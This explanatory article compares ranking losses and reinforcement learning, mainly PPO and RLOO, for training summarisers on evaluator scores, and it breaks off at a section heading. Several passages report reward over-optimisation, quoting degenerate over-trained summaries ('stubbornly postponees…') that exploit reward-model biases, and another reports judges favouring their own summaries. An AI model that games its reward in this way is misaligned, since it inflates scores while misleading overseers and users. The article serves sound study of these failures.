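# Training summarisers on evaluator scores: ranking losses and reinforcement learning compared

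## How summaries are scored, and why a score gives no gradient

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to condense a document into a short text that keeps its main content. Today's programs are language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers can improve a summariser by training it to imitate good summaries, or by having an automatic evaluator score its summaries and adjusting the model to raise the scores. The difficulty with the second method is that the evaluator returns only a number, with no indication of how to change the model's billions of weights to raise it. Reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ranking losses are three ways to address this problem, and researchers disagree about the resources each one needs and how easily it goes wrong.

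### How a summariser writes, and what imitation teaches it

A summariser (reinforcement learning papers call it the policy) writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the network takes in the document and the summary so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The program draws one token, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole summary Y of a document X is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm is a sum:

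log p(Y | X) = log p(y₁ | X) + log p(y₂ | y₁, X) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

This sum is the sequence log-probability. Its terms are all zero or negative, so long summaries get low values simply for being long. If every token has probability 0.5, a 20-token summary has a log-probability of −13.9 and a 40-token one has −27.7. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-probability, which is −0.69 for both. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) uses this normalisation, while *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides by length raised to an adjustable power.

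Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of each reference summary given its document. At each position, the target distribution puts probability 1 on the reference's next token and 0 on all others, so the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is easy to compute because the reference text is fixed and its log-probability varies smoothly with the model's weights.

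A model with zero loss would give the reference all the probability and every other summary none. As Liu and colleagues point out in *BRIO*, a nearly correct summary and a very bad one would then both get zero probability, and nothing in the objective raises the first above the second. In use, though, the model nearly always writes something other than the reference. They tested BART, a summariser trained in the standard way, on the best and worst of several summaries it had produced for each news article, judged by word overlap with the reference. BART gave the better summary the higher probability 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the better summaries averaged 54 points of overlap out of 100 and the worse ones 33.

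### Four kinds of scorer

The most common scorer is ROUGE, which counts the units that a summary shares with summaries written by people (Lin, 2004). ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

For example, the reference might be "The council approved the budget. Two members voted against it." and the summary "The council passed the budget. Two members opposed it." The reference has ten words, the summary has nine, and seven match, counting "the" twice. Recall is 7/10, precision is 7/9, and their harmonic mean, the usual ROUGE-1 score, is 0.74. The summary "The council approved the budget. Two members voted for it." is false, but nine of its ten words match, so it gets a higher ROUGE-1 score of 0.90.

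A summary's score also depends on which reference it is compared with. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored human-written summaries of the same news article against one another, and the ROUGE-1 scores for a single article spanned about 35 points on average. Scores for the outputs of competing systems spanned less than 20 points, though the two figures are based on different sets of references. ROUGE is still the default metric, and they found it in 79% of recent summarisation papers, compared with 44% for BERTScore, the next most common reference-based metric.

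BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, convert each token into a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence, and compare embeddings instead of spellings. The formula, as *QAScore* (2022) gives it, has three parts:

- precision = the average, over the summary's tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token
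- recall = the average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest similarity to any summary token
- BERTScore = the harmonic mean of the two

When the score compares word embeddings, "opposed" can earn credit as a match for "voted against". "For" can probably also earn credit as a match for "against", because words that appear in the same contexts tend to have similar embeddings and the formula doesn't measure whether the summary is true.

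A reward model starts from human opinion instead. Annotators read two summaries of one document and pick the better, and a neural network with a single number r as its output trains on their choices. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in r into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training raises the log of this probability for whichever summary the annotator chose. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance that people will prefer it is 73%, and if it leads by two points, 88%. The predictions depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change them, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

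The remaining kind of scorer is a general language model with a prompt, which researchers call an LLM judge. The prompt contains the document, the summary and some criteria, and the model returns a rating, often from 1 to 5, or a ranking. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, thought such ratings too coarse and had the language model do smaller jobs that add up to a percentage. It checks each summary sentence for factual errors. It then goes through a list of key facts, each a short sentence with one piece of information from the source, and marks which summary sentences, if any, contain that fact. Three scores follow:

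- faithfulness = sentences with no factual error / all summary sentences
- completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts
- conciseness = summary sentences that match a key fact / all summary sentences

In their example, a summary has three sentences and the document has four key facts. Only one of the three sentences has no errors, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary contains three of the four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Two of the three sentences match a key fact, so conciseness is 67%.

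### How well the scores match human readers

Song and colleagues compared scorers on two sets of human-annotated news summaries, one for faithfulness and one for the other two criteria. The figures are correlations between the scorer's value and the human value for each summary, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Scorer | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
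| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.387 | 0.324 |
| BERTScore | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.008 |
| FineSurE, key facts written by people | 0.688 | 0.505 | 0.833 |
| FineSurE, key facts extracted by GPT-4 | 0.571 | 0.438 | same method |

The third row slightly overstates FineSurE's performance on completeness and conciseness, because the human scores come from the same list of key facts that FineSurE received. The fourth row is a better guide when nobody has written key facts by hand. In that row, FineSurE still beats ROUGE, but by less than one might expect.

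A scorer can also rank whole systems correctly while misjudging single summaries, and training uses single summaries. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics and several LLM judges on seven datasets using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The highest value, a τ of 1.00 on patent summaries, is only just statistically significant, so it must come from ranking about five items, which must be systems. On summaries of Reddit posts, a τ of 0.05 is highly significant, so the comparison must cover thousands of individual summaries. The values there are much lower, with ROUGE-L reaching 0.24 for accuracy, BERTScore 0.29 and the best judge 0.35. The judges were small by current standards, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and did badly on long government reports. Combining three of them gave a τ of at most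 0.02 for coverage on those reports, while the best older metric reached 0.58.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people rate the summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 small judges on SummEval, a standard set of news summaries rated by three experts and five crowd workers. The judges' quality estimates correlated at 0.37 with those of all eight people. Leaving out judges below 7 billion parameters raised this to 0.41, and leaving out the crowd workers as well raised it to 0.69. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement between SummEval's experts and its crowd workers was 0.247 at best, on a scale where 0 is chance.

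Larger models are better judges. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models rank six summaries of each document, and compared the rankings with those of crowd workers. The models and workers agreed on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs, depending on the judge and the criterion. However, one of the six summaries was human-written, and both mostly ranked it above the rest, so the third of pairs that included it were probably easy. Training requires finer distinctions, between candidates that one summariser wrote about the same document. Judges are less reliable when summaries are similar. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a test of nine small judges, the order of presentation had more influence when the machine's summary resembled the human one.

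Models used as judges also tend to score their own summaries higher. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues included each model's ratings of its own summaries, GPT-5.4's coherence score went from 0.02 points below that of the human summaries to 0.13 points above it. This is a reason to be cautious about scores when the scorer and the summariser share an origin.

People do not agree perfectly either, so a correlation of 1 is out of reach. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), annotators scored how well video summaries covered their sources. The scores of pairs of annotators correlated at 0.72 to 0.78, and an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.71 with the annotators' average. The average is easier to match than one annotator's scores, because averaging three people's scores removes some of the noise.

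### Are reward models and metrics the same thing?

Reinforcement learning researchers build reward models, and language generation researchers build metrics such as ROUGE. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two are the same kind of tool. Both take generated text and return a number that should track human preference, and both are affected by spurious cues such as length or a confident tone. Yet by his count, fewer than 10% of the works cited in either field's papers come from the other field.

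He backs this with two small experiments. The first compared a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022 with GPT-4o at picking the better of two translations. The metric chose correctly more often from English into Chinese (86% to 80%) and less often from German into English (59% to 71%). The second tested how well scorers judge whether an article supports a summary. A metric trained on that task correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, and the best prompted judge at 0.50. Two strong judges agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, so a second judge may just repeat the first one's mistakes. These mixed results support testing both kinds of scorer on the same benchmarks more than preferring metrics.

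Gehrmann does not want the two fields to merge. Metrics tend to measure one narrow quality, while a reward model may have to cover many tasks and a company's policies. He also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A rise in the score used to train a summariser is therefore weak evidence that its summaries have improved.

### Two obstacles between a score and the weights

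Training a neural network requires a gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the objective. When the objective is a score, there are two separate obstacles to computing the gradient.

One reason a score gives no gradient is the scorer itself. ROUGE counts matching words, and the count can be seven or eight but nothing in between. FineSurE's conciseness score for a three-sentence summary can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A function that moves in steps has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Using a commercial language model as the scorer adds another barrier, because its users can see its output but can't access its weights. Liu, Ding and Henao deliberately treat the scorer as a black box so they can swap in a better one without changing the rest of their method.

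The other obstacle is that the summariser samples discrete tokens, which stops a gradient from reaching its weights even when the scorer is differentiable, such as a reward model running on the trainer's own machine. Suppose the summariser gives "approved" a probability of 0.60 and "passed" 0.40, and the program draws "approved". A small change to the weights might raise 0.60 to 0.61, but the word drawn is still "approved", so the reward model receives the same text and returns the same score.

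The *expected* score, however, does change smoothly. Write S(Y) for the score of summary Y and J for the average score over everything the model might write:

J = Σ p(Y | X) · S(Y)

The scores in this sum are constants, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. Taking the gradient (∇) therefore gives

∇J = Σ S(Y) · ∇p(Y | X)

The derivative of a logarithm supplies the next step. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, one can replace ∇p with p · ∇log p:

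∇J = Σ p(Y | X) · S(Y) · ∇log p(Y | X)

This is the score-function identity, in which "score function" is the statisticians' name for ∇log p and does not refer to S. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own summaries, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling a few instead of summing over every possible summary, which would be infeasible. For each sample, the trainer needs the value of S and the gradient of the summary's log-probability, which SFT already computes. It does not need the scorer's derivative, so ROUGE, a reward model and a prompted judge all work equally well.

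The gradient estimate from a single sampled summary is noisy. Suppose a model can write only two summaries: A, with probability 0.6 and score 0.2, and B, with probability 0.4 and score 0.8. If a single weight equals the log-odds of A, the gradient of log p is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. Drawing A gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and drawing B gives 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48. The average is 0.6 × 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.48 = −0.144, the correct gradient, which lowers the weight and favours B. But the model draws A 60% of the time, and each of those draws raises the weight instead.

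Subtracting the expected score, 0.44, from each score before multiplying by the gradient of log p changes the two estimates to −0.096 and −0.216. Both now have the correct sign. Their probability-weighted average is still −0.144, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the gradients of log p therefore average to zero. The number subtracted is called the baseline, and the score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

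### Weighting samples or ordering them

Methods that use this identity are called policy-gradient methods. They sample summaries, score them, and weight the gradient of each summary's log-probability by its score or advantage. The best known, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adds mechanisms to keep the updates stable.

The alternative is to use the scores only for sorting. The trainer samples several candidate summaries for one document and ranks them by score. Their text is fixed, so each has a differentiable log-probability, just as a reference summary does in SFT. The loss then trains the model to give better candidates higher probabilities than worse ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a loss contrastive when it compares two or more examples instead of treating each one independently. The margin ranking loss in *BRIO* is contrastive, and so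 is the loss in DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

Sorting candidates by score discards the size of the gaps between them. Scores of 0.90 and 0.10 produce the same order as 0.51 and 0.50, though the order of the second pair may be an accident of the scorer. But stretching the scale doesn't change the order, which is useful when the scale is as arbitrary as a reward model's. More fundamentally, policy gradients estimate the slope of the expected score itself, whereas a ranking loss improves the ordering of a given set of candidates. After training with a ranking loss, one still has to check whether the model writes better summaries.

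Liu, Ding and Henao repeat the common view that PPO and DPO suffer from high variance, instability or prohibitive compute requirements, and that ranking losses scale better. Grouping PPO with DPO is a little odd, because DPO never weights a sampled summary by its score. The sampling noise in the toy case above comes from that weighting, so any instability in DPO must have another cause.

### Drift and over-optimisation

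Either approach can carry a summariser far from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model p and the reference model q, a frozen copy of the starting model:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

Suppose at some point q gives "approved" and "passed" probabilities of 0.5 each, while p gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two models matched. For a whole summary, the trainer can estimate the divergence by sampling summaries from p and averaging log p(Y | X) − log q(Y | X). Reinforcement learning on language models commonly maximises the score minus a multiple of this divergence, so moving further from the starting model improves the objective only if the score rises by more than the penalty.

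Such restraint is needed because of over-optimisation, the stage at which further training still raises the scorer's score while quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls. Lambert traces it to the reward being at best a proxy for what people want. If a summariser is trained on FineSurE's completeness score alone, it at first picks up key facts that it used to miss, and readers agree that its summaries have improved. After a while the easiest way to catch one more fact is to write more, and training heads towards reproducing the whole article, which would score 100% for completeness but be useless as a summary. A KL penalty slows this down, but a given divergence incurs the same penalty whether it comes from adding missing facts or from padding.

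## PPO on Reddit posts: OpenAI's summariser of 2020

Before researchers trained summarisers on human preferences, they trained them on ROUGE. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did this with a small recurrent network and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They used a policy gradient with an unusual baseline. For each article, the network writes one summary by sampling and another by taking the most probable word at every step. The second summary's ROUGE-L score is the baseline, and the advantage is the sampled summary's score minus this baseline. If the sampled summary scores 0.45 and the baseline is 0.40, training raises the sampled summary's probability, with a weight of 0.05. If the sampled summary scores 0.35 instead, training lowers its probability.

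They compared three versions of the network: one trained by imitation only, one trained further on ROUGE-L, and one trained further on a mixture of the two losses. Five crowd workers then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
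| Mixture of both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores produced by far the least readable summaries, which tended to end in fragments. One, about a Formula One race, ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation version's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

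Adding the imitation loss fixed the readability problem, presumably because it kept the network close to ordinary English. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the problem came from ROUGE and how much from the training method. OpenAI's project three years later changed both and included a test that helps to separate their effects.

### The posts and the people who judged them

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) replaced ROUGE with a reward model. They used TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts that their writers had briefly summarised. They removed duplicates, long posts and posts on unsuitable topics, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169. About two-thirds of these are about relationships.

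OpenAI used Reddit posts instead of news articles, the more usual choice, because copying the opening sentences works badly on Reddit posts but would have been hard to beat on news. Its labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to the human-written reference summary.

OpenAI's web page about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports about 80 labellers, all contractors paid by the hour. They compared summaries from many sources, including the original posters, the imitation-trained models and earlier reinforcement learning runs. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one subset of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

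Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in the dataset. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole pipeline with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and trained on 92,858 comparisons from the released training split. Anyone repeating the work should therefore check how many comparisons their copy contains.

### From choices to a score

The reward model began as a copy of the imitation-trained summariser, with a new output layer that outputs a single score. Its loss is minus the log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

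The larger of OpenAI's two main reward models, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched individual labellers' choices on 70.8% of pairs of summaries written by a small imitation-trained summariser. Labellers agreed with one another on 68.6% of those pairs, so the model matched a labeller's choice about as often as another labeller did.

The reward model had some clear faults, though. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, also tended to favour summaries that wrongly asked for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The small model scored the altered summaries higher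 about two times in three. It probably learned this from the many relationship posts, which usually do ask for advice.

### One round of PPO

The policy also began as a copy of the imitation-trained summariser. Its reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from that starting point:

R(X, Y) = r(X, Y) − β · log( p(Y | X) / q(Y | X) )

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy p and the reference model q. The main runs used β = 0.05, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy finished with a divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7 points. Moving that far from the reference model was worthwhile only if it raised the reward model's score by at least 0.7 points. If one summary scores 0.7 points higher than another, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it 67% of the time. The penalty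 also discourages the policy from writing the same kind of summary every time, and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

One round of training has five steps:

1. The policy samples a summary for each post in a batch, and the trainer records the probability of every token.
2. The reward model scores each finished summary.
3. The reference model gives its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty. Because a summary's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the trainer can charge the penalty token by token, while the score arrives only at the end.
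4. A value network predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The trainer uses these predictions to work out an advantage for each token.
5. The trainer updates the policy with a clipped objective, and updates the value network to make its predictions more accurate. It goes over the batch four times and then samples a new one.

The main PPO runs used a million summaries. PPO training doesn't require reference summaries, so the researchers could also use posts whose own TL;DRs they had filtered out.

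Step 4 deals with a problem of credit. A 40-token summary gets one score, and some of its tokens deserve more of the credit than others. Suppose the value network predicts a reward of 0.2 before a token and 0.5 after it. The token has improved the outlook by 0.3. PPO's formula for this comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. With no discount for later rewards, which is the setting OpenAI used for summaries, it is

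δₜ = rₜ + V(t+1) − V(t)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

V(t) is the prediction before token t, rₜ is any reward or penalty that arrives with the token, and Aₜ is the token's advantage. If λ is 0, a token gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction. This signal is steady but only as good as the value network. If λ is 1, the predictions in between cancel out and the advantage is the reward that followed minus V(t). This is noisier but relies less on the predictions. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a change 20 tokens later counts for 36% of its size.

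Step 5 needs clipping because the trainer uses each batch several times. After one update, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the summaries, and the advantages become less reliable as it moves away. Write ρ for the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability that the token had when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

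where clip holds ρ between the two limits. Schulman and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2. Take a token with an original probability of 0.40 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.48, and after that there is nothing more to gain from this batch. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.32. The minimum matters when an update has moved a token the wrong way. If the probability of a good token has slipped to 0.28, ρ is 0.7, and the minimum selects the unclipped term, which still has a gradient that pushes the probability back up.

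Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so its limits move with each batch. A policy could stay within those limits in every round and still end up very far from the original summariser. The KL penalty always compares the policy with that original summariser.

The original evidence for clipping came from tests on seven simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 1 is the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on the size of each update. Language models start with a much better policy than a robot that can't yet walk, so these results don't show whether language models need the same limits on each update.

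In all, four networks take part:

| Network | Starts as a copy of | Changes during PPO? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Imitation-trained summariser | Yes | Writes the summaries |
| Reference model | Imitation-trained summariser | No | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Already trained on human choices | No | Scores finished summaries |
| Value network | Reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward still to come |

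All four models were the same size, so PPO needed a lot of memory. An earlier OpenAI project had saved memory by sharing weights between the policy and the value network. Stiennon and colleagues tested this and got clearly lower rewards, because early updates to the value predictions can damage the policy's language.

Recent summarisers often use GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO removes the value network and compares each summary's reward with those of other summaries of the same document. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) and *SUMONE* (2026) both use it. A prompted language model also often replaces the trained reward model. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026), for example, a frozen copy of the summariser scores summaries of TL;DR posts.

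### What the labellers preferred

OpenAI's labellers compared each model's summaries with the original posters' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model reached 70%, according to OpenAI.

Some of that gain came from length. The labellers liked longer summaries, and the PPO models learned to write close to the length limit. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a statistical model that predicts the labellers' choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and how their lengths compare, then setting the lengths equal. This lowered the larger model's 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

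Labellers also scored the summaries out of 7. The larger PPO model's summaries got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for the imitation-trained model's. The improvement was largest in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. The posters' summaries were fairly easy to beat because Reddit users write them quickly and without pay, so beating them is a lesser achievement than writing as well as a careful human.

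The models also did well on news articles, although neither the imitation data nor the human comparisons included news. The larger model averaged 5.25 out of 7 with summaries of about 175 characters. A model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 5.4 with summaries of about 300 characters.

These results are good evidence that training on human preferences beats imitating whatever summaries are available, but weaker evidence for PPO itself. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid labelling, and the researchers could not afford to spend the same amount on high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. They also did not train a policy on the same reward model with a different algorithm. PPO for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the experiment doesn't show whether a method using less compute would have done as well.

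The result seems to be repeatable. Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds each and the same learning rate for all. Larger models again won more often against the posters' summaries, this time with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and the two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. However, they list more than 20 implementation details to get right. For example, many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill empty space. Training then ignores the end marker along with the filler, and the model often never learns to stop. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, must also be turned off, because it changes the token probabilities from one pass to the next, which corrupts both ρ and the KL penalty.

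### Weakening the penalty

Stiennon and colleagues then deliberately over-optimised policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They ran PPO with different values of β and had labellers compare the results with the reference summaries. The policies improved at first. At lower values of β, the reward model's predictions kept rising, but the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries fell behind those predictions and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Later researchers fitted curves to the rise and fall in labellers' preference.

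A policy's KL divergence is quite sensitive to β. Three of the policies trained against this reward model, with β set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, had KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 respectively. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 made the divergence five times as large.

The researchers published samples from a policy over-trained to a divergence of about 250 from the reference model. In a 50-token summary, that would make each token, on a geometric average, about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. In one post, a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics asks if it is too late. The over-trained summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continues with complaints about long-term fitness and a plea for a change of policy. Summaries of other posts follow almost the same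 pattern, though you can still tell roughly what each post was about. A landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, an employee "stubbornly postponees replacement", and nearly every summary ends with a plea for help.

The pleading closely resembles the small reward model's bias towards "What should I do?", though the researchers don't make that connection and may have found the bias in a later version of the model. OpenAI's example summary from a well-trained policy has a milder oddity. It includes the question "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?", but the post mentions the worry and the city without suggesting that they are related.

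OpenAI's summaries were best when their predicted reward was about the same as that of the top 1% of the reference summaries, and they got worse above that level. There, the reward model was giving scores that almost no summary in the dataset had received, and its training data contained few examples that could show whether those scores were deserved.

### Best-of-N: optimising without training

Several things can make a PPO run produce nonsense, including a scorer that rewards the wrong thing, a learning rate that is too high, or an inaccurate value network. Best-of-N selection isolates the effect of the scorer. The trained summariser writes N summaries of a post, the scorer ranks them, and the program keeps the top one. With N = 1 the scorer has no influence, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. This process updates no weights, so if two scorers choose from the same summariser's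 samples and one picks worse summaries, the difference comes from the scorer. Only the order of the scores matters, so the test can compare ROUGE with a reward model despite their different scales.

Stiennon and colleagues ran the test on ROUGE and three reward models, using summaries generated by the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained model and values of N up to 2,048. As N grew, the summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving much sooner than those selected by the reward models, and they peaked at a much lower rate of human preference. This fills the gap left by the 2017 experiment by showing that ROUGE is a poor target even without policy-gradient training.

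Optimising for ROUGE is likely to bring limited gains, because ROUGE gives its highest score to a copy of the reference. The labellers compared each summary with that same reference, so even a perfect ROUGE score would only earn a tie. ROUGE also becomes less informative as summaries get better. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50%, which is chance level, of pairs from the larger PPO model. The large reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of the PPO pairs.

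Best-of-N can also be compared with PPO. At the same average reward, labellers found summaries from the two methods about equally good, but PPO had moved further from the original summariser. To measure the distance for best-of-N, the researchers used a formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives a KL divergence of 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, compared with 14 and 18 for the two main PPO policies. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a model can write only two outputs, each with probability 0.5, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same summary twice among its N samples. Since the correction can only lower the divergence for best-of-N,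 PPO did drift further, which means that a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Best-of-N is far too inefficient for everyday use at these sizes, because each finished summary requires up to 2,048 drafts. It is also a less demanding test of a scorer than PPO, because it can choose only from the original summariser's drafts, and that model would almost never produce "stubbornly postponees". PPO can keep changing the policy until such phrases become likely. A scorer that fails with best-of-N is therefore unlikely to work well for training, but one that passes may still fail later.

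Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind on general assistant tasks in *RewardBench 2*. A reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicted well how it would perform in best-of-N selection. It predicted PPO results less reliably, and those results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model.

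## Is variance the problem? PPO against simpler policy gradients

PPO uses a value network and a clipped objective because policy-gradient estimates have high variance, meaning that estimates from different samples scatter widely around the true gradient. If the variance is low for a pretrained summariser, removing both could save a lot of memory without making training worse.

### Where the noise comes from

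Much of the noise comes from giving a whole summary a single score. Suppose a model is about to write either "approved" or "passed", each with probability 0.5, and "approved" adds 0.2 to the summary's score. The rest of the summary matters far more. Half the time it goes on to report the vote, which makes the score about 7, and half the time it doesn't, which makes it about 5. A single weight sets the log-odds of "approved", so the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 when the model writes "approved" and −0.5 when it writes "passed". Multiplying by the score gives these estimates:

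| Summary | Score | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline of 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approved", reports the vote | 7.2 | 3.60 | 0.55 |
| "approved", omits the vote | 5.2 | 2.60 | −0.45 |
| "passed", reports the vote | 7.0 | −3.50 | −0.45 |
| "passed", omits the vote | 5.0 | −2.50 | 0.55 |

Both columns of estimates average 0.05, the true gradient, but their standard deviations are 3.1 without the baseline and 0.5 with it. To bring the typical error of the average down to 0.05, a trainer would need about 3,800 summaries without the baseline and 100 with it.

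The baseline removes only what all the summaries have in common. The remaining noise comes from the vote, which affects the same score but has nothing to do with the choice of word. A perfect value network would remove this noise too. It would predict 6.1 before the word, 6.2 after "approved" and 6.0 after "passed". With PPO's λ set to 0, the advantage is the change in the prediction, so every sample gives an estimate of exactly 0.05.

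A real value network makes mistakes, though. If it swapped the last two predictions, every sample would give −0.05, and more sampling would not correct the error. This kind of error is called bias. A lower λ reduces variance but increases the risk of bias.

### REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE, a policy gradient from 1992, needs no value network. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, apply it to language models by treating the whole output as one action. For one sampled summary, the gradient estimate is

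g = (R(X, Y) − b) · ∇log p(Y | X)

where R is the reward after the KL penalty and b is the baseline. They set b to the average of all rewards so far in training. This is cheap, but it ignores differences between posts. If a post is easy to summarise, even its weaker summaries may score above b, and training then makes all of them more likely.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k summaries of each post and compares each one with the average of the others:

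g = (1/k) · Σᵢ [ R(X, Yᵢ) − (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ R(X, Yⱼ) ] · ∇log p(Yᵢ | X)

Suppose four summaries of a post get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The baseline for the last summary is the average of the other three rewards, which is 2, so its advantage is 4. The other summaries' advantages, calculated the same way, are −2.67, −1.33 and 0. Leaving a summary's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that summary.

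With two samples, RLOO comes very close to a ranking loss. Ahmadian and colleagues show that the loss becomes

½ · (R(Y₊) − R(Y₋)) · (log p(Y₋) − log p(Y₊))

where Y₊ is the better summary and Y₋ the worse. This is a simple contrastive loss multiplied by the gap between the scores, so a gap of 0.8 has 40 times the effect of a gap of 0.02. RLOO also needs fresh samples from the current policy, while a ranking loss can use a fixed set of candidates.

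### The comparison on Reddit posts

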